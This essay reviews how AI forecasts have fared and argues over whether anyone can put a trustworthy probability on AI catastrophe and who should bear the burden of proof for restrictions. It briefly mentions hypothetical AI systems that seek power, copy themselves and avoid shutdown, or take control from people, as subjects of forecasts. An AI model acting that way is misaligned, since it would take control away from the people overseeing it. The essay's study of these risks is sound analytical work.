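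In November, new evidence suggested that AI was speeding up AI progress more than the *AI 2027* scenario had projected for that date. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that, if METR is right, AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is about five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4%.

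Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Naam looked at the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. At 80% success, projections from benchmarks were 33 times longer than what OpenAI saw in its own work and 41 times longer than what Google saw. The *AI 2027* figures were more than 110 times too long for both companies. Naam and METR could both be right, since AI might greatly speed up research through many short tasks while still failing at long ones. But the two measures lead to very different conclusions about whether *AI 2027* is on schedule, and both depend on what happens inside a few companies.

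### Timelines that nobody can score yet

The forecasters have changed their estimates quickly. One milestone they track is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. By August it had moved to November 2027. The forecasters also disagreed with each other. In August, Lifland's median was January 2030, with a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive after October 2070.

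The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects a slower pace. In April and May 2026 the organisers asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert sees an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047 on the same condition. Multiplying the experts' figures gives very roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

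In November the AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That is a higher probability for the next 13 months than the panel gave for the next 13 years. Part of the gap comes from the conditions attached to the forecasts. The Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, while the panel's definition requires a product on sale at a limited price. The panel also answered before METR published its estimate. These differences hardly seem enough to explain the whole gap.

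Waiting until 2028 may not settle the matter. The Project gives a 35–65% chance that no such AI will have arrived by then, so that outcome would favour the panel's view over the Project's by a factor of less than three.

Superforecasters, whose AI forecasts in 2022 were far off, have since raised their expectations of AI's impact more than experts have. The Institute asked panel members twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Among those who answered both times, the average rating rose by 0.39 of a level for superforecasters and 0.20 for experts.

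### Economic effects

Forecasters have badly underestimated AI companies' revenue. In the survey that Epoch AI scored, the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey's starting figure was a few months old, but this explains only part of the gap. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, when in fact it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Superforecasters later predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and according to Todd they had $100 billion by July.

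Revenue measures what customers pay for AI, which may differ a lot from AI's effect on the economy. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd judges that they were right. They slightly underestimated the share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025, forecasting 4% when the actual share was 5.7%.

Predictions about work have a worse record when they come from famous people. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, lists five well-known predictions that have come due, and four were wrong. Three of those four were about work: that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The one that came true was a gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad. Five predictions chosen for their fame are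 a poor sample, and the site counts a prediction as wrong if it comes true late. Todd, who allows for delay, considers company leaders only a little too optimistic, because what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months.

Forecasters have also overestimated how much the public would care about AI. In the 2025 survey, the median respondent thought 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Public concern was also the largest error the AI Futures Project found in its scenario. However, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* suggests the survey question may be a poor measure, since AI seems to be on more people's minds than a year ago. The scenario also had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, which does not appear to have happened.

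### Harms

The closest thing to scored forecasts of harm comes from the same 2025 survey. Its organisers used OpenAI's own risk ratings as a stand-in for dangers such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of human control. OpenAI at the time rated its models low, medium, high or critical in four areas, and respondents estimated the chance that each rating would go up during the year.

| Area | Possible change | Median forecast | Did it happen? |
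|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

The three forecasts that resolved have a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill. On the weapons question, which forecasters missed, many respondents argued that models would struggle to invent truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they overlooked that a model could also reach the high rating by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training.

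Even a perfect score here would be little evidence about harm, because the ratings describe what a model could help someone do. A rating can rise without anyone being hurt, and it can stay low while people misuse older models. OpenAI also decided the ratings and could change the categories, as it did with persuasion.

In 2021, before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026. Collier (2026) reviewed it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* and found that it got much of the technology right, including AI assistants and models that work for longer before they answer. The story also predicted that AI propaganda and censorship would divide people into separate internets by 2026. This harm mostly did not occur, although the technology it required largely arrived.

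Kokotajlo's usual explanation was that governments, companies and political parties had been slower than feared to use AI for such purposes, but he told Collier that this might be wrong too. The people who run bot farms don't publish their results, so AI propaganda might have had the predicted effect without anyone noticing, or it might have had almost no effect. Forecasters can look up a benchmark score the day it appears, but they may be unable to agree on the outcome of a forecast about a harm like this one even years after its date has passed.

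### Does faster progress mean greater danger?

It is tempting to conclude that people who underestimated AI progress have underestimated its danger too. If a harm requires some capability, its probability by a given date $T$ is a product of two numbers:

$$P(\text{harm by } T) = P(\text{capability by } T) \times P(\text{harm by } T \mid \text{capability by } T)$$

The forecasts that have been scored mostly concern what AI will be able to do, rather than how likely people are to use it to cause harm. Suppose an expert in 2022 gave a 20% chance that by 2030 AI would be able to disable a power grid unaided, and a 5% chance that, if so, someone would use it to cause a long national blackout by then. The expert's estimate of the chance of such a blackout is therefore 1%. If the capability arrives early, the 20% becomes 100% and the estimate rises to 5%. But the 5% was also a guess. If it should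 have been 0.5%, because grid operators improve their defences or few people want to attack, the chance of a blackout is 0.5%, half the original estimate, even though the expert badly underestimated AI progress.

Faster progress also matters less over longer periods. The median expert on the Institute's panel already gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Raising that to 100% would multiply the risk for the century by only 1.25, unless early arrival also changes the risk AGI poses once it arrives. It might well, since people would have less time to prepare. That is the best argument for linking the two errors, but it depends on how quickly defences improve, which none of these surveys measured.

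In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy, measured by 2025, and their beliefs about long-term risks. If the same misjudgement had led to low forecasts of both progress and danger, the most accurate participants might be expected to worry more about the long term. This is only weak evidence against a shared misjudgement, because accuracy was measured across all 38 questions, many of which had nothing to do with AI. In the survey for 2025, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 also forecast no better than people who expected it later.

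Forecasts that underestimated progress are better evidence about how much time a government has. When the panel's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. A regulator who had planned to have rules for three-hour tasks ready by December would have been about seven months late.

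## Can anyone put a trustworthy probability on an AI catastrophe?

Experts' estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something about as bad, range from almost 0% to almost 100%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites estimates from two well-known AI researchers, 99% from Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero from Yann LeCun. A government that wanted to use one of these estimates would need a reason to choose it over the others.

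The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that there is no good reason to trust estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In their view, a forecaster can defend a probability to a sceptic by pointing to past cases, a theory or a personal record of accurate forecasts, and none of these works for extinction caused by AI. They don't object to researchers making such forecasts or companies using them, but they do object to governments relying on them to restrict what people may do, for instance by banning the open release of models.

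### Past cases and theory

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Statisticians call such a set of past cases a reference class. There is never one correct reference class, but for car insurance the choice may change the estimate by only about 20%. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried using extinct animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which is what forecasters are most unsure about.

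They contrast AI with asteroids. No asteroid has ever wiped out humanity, but scientists can still estimate the chance that one will, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size rises. This lets them extrapolate to impacts larger than any on record. Data from nuclear tests and some physics indicate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide.

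A long record is much less useful without the physics. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, gives the example of terrorism. Researchers listed more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found that the death tolls followed a regular curve. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists will cause extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this number seriously, because the curve fits death tolls that differ by a factor of about a thousand, and the extrapolation stretches it by a further factor of ten million. A very slight downward bend in the curve could make the answer a thousand times lower. An equivalent record for AI would have far fewer deaths, and they would involve today's systems rather than the future ones that people fear.

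Some forecasters split the catastrophe into steps and estimate each one. Hadshar, who wrote up the 2022 tournament's AI forecasts with its organisers, cites an estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith for the period to 2070. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that people will be able to build AI systems capable of advanced planning at a feasible cost, and an 80% chance that they will then have strong incentives to use them. The third step, at 40%, is that systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will prove much harder to build than attractive-looking ones that do. The last, at 65%, is that some systems in use will then seek power and cause over a trillion dollars of damage. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the overall chance is their product:

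$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \approx 0.14$$

The steps help two people see where they disagree, but each figure is still a guess. Lowering every figure by ten percentage points would make the result 6%, and raising every figure by ten points would make it 25%.

The method can also go wrong when the steps are linked. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming he had a 50% chance of surviving each stage. titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was ignoring that a candidate who survives the early stages is probably stronger than he first appeared, and so more likely to survive the later ones. Carlsmith's method allows for such links, but only if the forecaster fully imagines a world in which the earlier steps have happened.

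### The tournament's estimates

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where superforecasters did so badly on short-term AI questions, also estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining alive.

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

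Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the experts' upper quartile is at least a hundred times the superforecasters' lower quartile, even though the participants had spent months trying to persuade each other. People in the same group also disagreed widely. The experts' median is eight times the superforecasters', but the experts' upper quartile is 48 times their own lower quartile. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons, they found speculation and no quantitative models. Some participants suggested that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster, and others that it might look for resources in space and leave people alone.

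The superforecasters' estimates were low partly because many doubted that very advanced AI would arrive in time. In a follow-up survey, the 78 who replied gave a median estimate of 1% for extinction by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. Their median during the tournament, without that assumption, had been 0.225%. Hadshar reports that the experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6%. The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, so their own reasoning now supports a higher estimate than they gave in 2022, though still one much lower than the experts'.

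Participants' short-term accuracy was almost unrelated to their estimates of long-term risk, so a government can't use accuracy so far to choose between the worried and the unworried. This is only weak evidence that forecasting skill is irrelevant, because there was little difference in skill to compare. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

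### Trying to settle the disagreement

Despite the rewards for persuasive arguments, four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, since nobody could prove them wrong for decades. They note that the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. However, someone who sincerely expected the danger to come late would make the same forecasts.

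The organisers then ran a smaller, more intensive exercise, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In April and May 2023 they brought together eleven specialists who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Both groups read background material, argued online and by video, and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

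| Median forecast | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

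The worried group moved by five percentage points, but not necessarily because of the sceptics. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of those said they did so because AI risk had begun to get more attention from politicians and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4.

One of the best questions Rosenberg and colleagues found was whether METR or a similar group would discover by 2030 that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The participants estimated in advance how they would respond to either answer. On average, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 (5%). The researchers had hoped for more, but they point out that people who disagree this much are unlikely to find one question that settles the matter, because if it existed they would probably disagree less already.

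The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap. They started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated. The worried group thought that the arrival of a more intelligent species had often been fatal for less intelligent ones, and they were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. Most of the disagreement may therefore remain even in 2030.

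The study can't show what a typical superforecaster would conclude after 80 hours of argument, because the organisers chose people who already disagreed strongly. Its definition of catastrophe also covered extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years, but left out a future in which AI systems hold all the power and keep most people alive. A commenter on the study considered such outcomes about three times as likely as the ones it counted.

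### How many forecasts would expose a bias?

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a forecaster could greatly exaggerate rare dangers without anyone being able to tell from the record. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%. They say each must answer about a trillion questions before F has a 95% chance of the better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, the number is about a hundred million.

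These numbers are so large because F and G answer different questions. An event with a 50% chance may or may not happen, so luck affects each forecaster's score far more than the tiny difference in skill. If F and G answered the same questions, they would get identical scores on the 99% where they agree, and luck on those questions would not affect the comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor don't work out this case, but the calculation is short.

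Call G's floor $\varepsilon$, so that $\varepsilon = 0.01$. On a question whose true probability $p$ is below the floor, G's expected Brier score is worse than F's by $(\varepsilon-p)^2$. On all other questions the difference is zero. The average difference per question is therefore

$$m = \int_0^{\varepsilon} (\varepsilon-p)^2\,dp = \frac{\varepsilon^3}{3}$$

The actual difference on a question depends on the outcome. G does slightly worse than F if the event doesn't happen, and better by about $2(\varepsilon-p)$ if it does. This gives a variance of approximately

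$$v = \int_0^{\varepsilon} 4p(\varepsilon-p)^2\,dp = \frac{\varepsilon^4}{3}$$

For F to be ahead with 95% probability after $N$ questions, the average difference has to be about 1.645 times its standard error, $\sqrt{v/N}$. Solving for $N$ gives

$$N = 1.645^2 \times \frac{v}{m^2} \approx 2.7 \times \frac{3}{\varepsilon^2} \approx 81{,}000$$

If every question has a true probability below 1%, none of them is wasted on cases where F and G agree. Both $m$ and $v$ are then a hundred times larger, so $N$ is a hundred times smaller. For the logarithmic score, $m$ and $v$ are both about $\varepsilon^2/4$, and the same steps give similar results:

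| Questions | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Different ones for F and G | 2 trillion | 2 billion |
| The same ones for both | 81,000 | 108,000 |
| The same ones, all with a true probability below 1% | 800 | 1,100 |

The top row is higher than Narayanan and Kapoor's own figures because they gave only orders of magnitude, without constant factors. As a rough check on the bottom row, 1,000 questions with true probabilities spread evenly below 1% should produce about five events, whereas G's forecasts imply ten.

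So researchers could detect this kind of exaggeration with around a thousand suitable questions, perhaps about bank failures, floods or disease outbreaks. They would need many more to detect a smaller floor. If someone never gives a probability below one in a million, detecting it would take around ten million questions about events even rarer than that.

The objection about reference classes still holds after the calculation. A forecaster who did well on a thousand rare floods and bank failures would have shown skill at judging those kinds of events, which have past records to learn from. AI catastrophe has no such record, and nobody knows which other events are similar enough to form a reference class.

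### Scoring forecasters against each other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) also proposes a way to score forecasts without waiting for the outcome. Organisers divide forecasters into two groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If people expect the other group to work hard and get close to the truth, their best strategy is to do the same.

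The method could easily reward laziness. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize if they all give the same number of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all say zero and win. Karger, Monrad and colleagues show that this trick fails if everyone knows that at least one of the three always makes a serious effort, and expects serious effort to lead to the same answer. Their mathematical model also assumes that each person's evidence is unbiased, meaning it is as likely to lead to an overestimate as an underestimate.

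One study tested the method on 1,284 people, who answered ten questions about events less than four weeks ahead, such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. Some expected a bonus for accuracy, some for matching a panel of superforecasters, and some had no incentive to be accurate. The first two groups were about equally accurate on the main measure, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of each forecast, the accuracy group did slightly better than the panel group. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that predicting an outside panel is closer to a different method, because the participants weren't predicting each other.

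For AI catastrophe, the assumption that the evidence is unbiased is the hardest to accept. If most forecasters share a mistake, each can earn a high score by repeating it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the tournament's medians are now public, so future participants can start from those and adjust slightly. Forecasts might then converge even if nobody has learned anything new about AI.

The tournament used reciprocal scoring for its questions beyond 2030, and the best scorers thought extinction from AI was less likely. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Among the top fifth of experts, a group of only five people, it was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all experts. For extinction from any cause, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports 1.1% among the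 best-scoring fifth of experts and 32% among the worst-scoring fifth.

People who understand others' views plausibly also judge the risk better, and Hadshar mentions some evidence that people with higher reciprocal scores tend to be more accurate on short-range questions. But superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts. A simpler explanation for the scores may be that people tend to assume others think as they do. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that those most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. Someone far above the median would then score badly whether or not they were right about AI.

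### Who answers, and how the question is put

The results of AI risk surveys depend heavily on who takes part. In 2023, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median of around 50% beforehand, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Slightly different wording and advances in AI between the surveys may explain part of the gap, but people who attend such an event are also likely to be worried already.

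Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that selection bias raises most estimates. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and people who fear it may be drawn to forecasting. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of experts and 9% of superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members consider AI a leading threat to humanity, according to figures from the full report that a commenter quoted under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The institute also found that participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological risks too, so some of the disagreement may come from people's general outlook and have little to do with AI.

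Selection can also push estimates down. Someone who considers AI extremely dangerous may refuse to work on it, and then won't appear in a survey of AI researchers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety, so some of them may be dismissing arguments they haven't heard. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions where predicting little change is often correct, and this habit could mislead them about an unprecedented technology. Narayanan and Kapoor leave such downward biases aside because they think the people who want restrictions should have to justify their numbers.

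The form of the question may matter even more. In a survey of 912 college graduates, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. The researchers then asked people from the same sample to answer in the form "1 in X", after showing them examples such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. titotal reports that the median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. The examples probably pulled answers down, but percentages may also pull them up, since people rarely use percentages for anything below 1%. Experts with settled views might be less affected, though even a much smaller effect could still change a policy.

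Ignorance can inflate estimates too. Someone who knows little about volcanoes might think it arrogant to be 99% sure that the Yellowstone supervolcano won't have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, and so estimate the chance at 5%. titotal puts the actual chance at about 1 in 14,000.

Narayanan and Kapoor think scoring rules also push estimates upward. Under the logarithmic score, anyone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster does better to report a figure near the top of their range. Suppose someone thinks the chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. They get the best expected score by reporting the average, 3.4%, although their middle estimate is only 0.1%. The average is the right figure for weighing expected losses, so this is not really a distortion. But a reader who sees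 only "3.4%" would not know that it comes almost entirely from the most pessimistic of the three possibilities.

### What a rough number is good for

*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, defends giving probabilities to one-off events. He argues that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not necessarily how much the forecaster knows. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin biased in an unknown direction. People who want to know how much evidence supports a number can ask. Alexander accepts that probabilities about AI are shakier than those about rockets or elections, but thinks that "5%" still conveys a shaky opinion better than "unlikely", which could mean 5% to one person and 25% to another.

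Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with this in principle, but they object that officials may mistake a guess for a measurement or not know how to interpret it. Lina Khan, then the head of the US Federal Trade Commission, estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15% and described herself as an optimist, which baffled experts. They argue that in such cases forecasters express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then interpret as vague fears again.

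Other defenders of forecasting reply that policymakers can learn more from how estimates change than from any single figure. On Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion, while newspapers were publishing confident articles on both sides. Forecasters can also say in advance which events would alarm them, and a government can watch for those events. This argument is stronger for a war months away than for AI catastrophe, where the 22 participants expected even their best question to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

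It is also hard to discuss policy without judging probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A reader commenting on their essay objected that this claim is subject to the same uncertainty as the forecasts they reject. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether those policies would also be good enough if the risk is high.

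Some decisions don't require a precise probability. When tournament participants divided extra money and researchers among the threats to humanity, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share, although their estimates of the risk differed by a factor of eight. One sceptic in the 22-person study wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance. A government could accept that reasoning for safety research, which costs little compared with the possible losses. A long ban on frontier models would cost much more, so it matters more whether the risk is 3% or one in a million.

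Even with a reliable overall probability, a government would not know what a restriction would achieve. Some tournament participants gave low estimates partly because they expected governments to regulate AI successfully. If a government used those estimates to argue against regulation, it would remove one of the reasons the estimates were low. Karger, Monrad and colleagues suggest asking for two forecasts, one as things stand and one that assumes a policy takes effect immediately, and taking the difference as the policy's effect. In their second study, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters did this for US policies against COVID-19. For AI, forecasters could estimate the chance of catastrophe with and without a particular access restriction, but nobody could check the difference against what happened, because only one of the two futures would occur.

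## If nobody can forecast well, who should bear the burden of proof?

When the evidence about an AI model is inconclusive, the side with the burden of proof loses, whether that is the developer or the people who want a restriction. Both sides cite the weakness of long-range forecasting but draw opposite conclusions from it.

### Liberty until someone shows danger

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on anyone who wants restrictions. They rely on the liberal democratic principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Officials owe the public an explanation for using their power, and a better one when the costs of a measure are high and fall unevenly. A ban on open-weight models, for example, would mostly hurt the firms and researchers who build on them. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the burden to optimists too,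 adding in a footnote that low estimates of AI risk would deserve the same scrutiny if anyone ever used them to justify restrictive policies.

In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan turned this into a sliding scale. A measure needs more justification if it restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, if it burdens people who would not cause the harm, or if the government bypasses normal lawmaking. They consider US export controls on chips modest, but worry much more about licensing that would give officials lasting control over which models anyone may publish.

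People can accept a burden of proof on AI restrictions without believing that AI is safe. Criminal courts acquit defendants when the evidence is inconclusive, even though some of them are guilty, because the courts consider a wrongful conviction worse than a wrongful acquittal. A burden of proof on AI restrictions needs a similar justification, which is harder to give because releasing a dangerous model might be far worse than restricting a safe one. The liberty principle doesn't settle the matter, because it most clearly protects choices that mainly affect the person who makes them, and a dangerous model would threaten people who never agreed to the risk. Reasonable people can also reject the belief that a model is safe enough to release.

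How strong the case for a restriction must be depends on the costs of the two errors. Let $C_R$ be the loss from restricting a model that would have been harmless, and $C_D$ the loss from releasing a dangerous one. Assume that the restriction would prevent the harm. Restricting then has the lower expected loss if the probability of danger is above

$$p^* = \frac{C_R}{C_R + C_D}$$

If the two errors are equally bad, $p^*$ is 50%, so the people who want the restriction must show that danger is more likely than not. If a wrongful release is 99 times as bad as a wrongful restriction, $p^*$ is 1%. A two-week delay does little harm, so a weak case can justify it, but a ten-year ban needs a much stronger one. The formula doesn't help estimate the probability of danger, but it makes a single burden of proof for all access restrictions look like a mistake.

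### The safe uncertainty fallacy

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen thinks nobody can foresee AI's longer-term effects, just as nobody at the beginning of printing or fossil fuels knew where they would lead. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as fairly unlikely. He also warns that people who argue about the future at length tend to become gloomier, because destruction is easier to describe than the many ways a society might hold together. He concludes that "we should take the plunge", though he supports work on making AI safer and has funded some of it.

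Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody has any idea what will happen, it will be fine. Alexander tried three candidates for the missing step that would make this argument work.

Alexander suggests that we can't assume an unprecedented event is safe just because nothing has killed everyone before. If astronomers spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth, the lack of previous starship disasters would reassure few people. With AI, people can also choose the reference class that suits them. Humans have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since they began farming, and none has killed everyone. But by Alexander's count, a more intelligent human species has replaced an earlier one about a dozen times, and the earlier one died out each time.

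Another method is to count extinction as one of a hundred possible outcomes and give it a chance of about 1%. But then the estimated risk from the starship would fall whenever someone thought of another thing that friendly aliens might want. The last candidate is to count a danger as zero until someone proves it. Alexander compares this to early 2020, when doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, although nobody had yet studied whether it did.

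These replies answer the argument that AI is safe because we don't know what it will do, but Alexander doesn't address another of Cowen's arguments. Cowen expected readers to ask whether they would board a plane with no idea whether it could land. He answered that nobody can stay on the ground, because the long period of American dominance without radical technological change is ending anyway. In his view, people will face deep uncertainty whatever they do about AI, so they might as well get something in return.

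That argument isn't fallacious, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Cowen draws. A government that can't keep the world as it is can still choose whether a model is released this month or next year. Like anyone who predicts that restrictions will do more harm than good, Cowen also relies on the kind of forecast he says nobody can make. He expects the good effects of AI to considerably outweigh the bad, and he rules out international cooperation.

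Ignorance is no better as an argument for alarm. Alexander suggests that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, even a meaningless one such as "bloxors are greeblic". Suppose someone knows nothing about whether AI will kill everyone, make everyone rich or change very little. Under this rule, each outcome gets 50%, and the total is 150%. Alexander doesn't use the rule for AI. He puts the chance of extinction at 33% after thinking about the question at length, so his case for worrying depends on his reasons for that estimate, which critics can question.

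### Can a government set "speculative" risks aside?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if it may really be zero and further research could show whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophe from misaligned AI in this category. They exclude nuclear war because more observation is unlikely to settle whether one will happen.

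The AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, doubts the distinction between forecasting AI and forecasting nuclear war. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, a quarter put the chance of one before 2050 below 16%, and another quarter put it above 40%. An unknown fact, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon, could also change the odds greatly. The paper accepts that AI is harder to forecast but treats the difference as one of degree.

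Even if the distinction holds, it is a poor reason to give speculative risks low priority. Astronomers kept measuring the asteroid YR4 until they knew its true risk, even though that risk might have been zero. If research can show whether an AI danger is real, a government has a reason to pay for that research early, and possibly to delay a release until the results are in.

The AI Futures Project also uses COVID-19 as an example. In early March 2020, some people extrapolated the growth in cases and expected a pandemic, while others trusted that the world usually changes slowly. The Project cites an article on this by Cowen, who leaned towards the first group. The example shows that waiting for proof can do great harm, but officials at the time could count infections and deaths, and they knew from earlier pandemics how respiratory viruses spread. Nobody has comparable data on AI systems taking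 control from people. The Project concedes that other scares came to nothing, perhaps including the one over Halley's Comet in 1910. It asks only that people use their best judgment and don't treat great uncertainty as certain safety. That is right, but it leaves open which restriction, if any, would be worthwhile.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments can't easily avoid the argument by waiting until they know more, because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma": acting early may lock in rules that don't work or even do harm, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed in the meantime. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, including people nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations.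 It makes no recommendation about how to resolve the dilemma.

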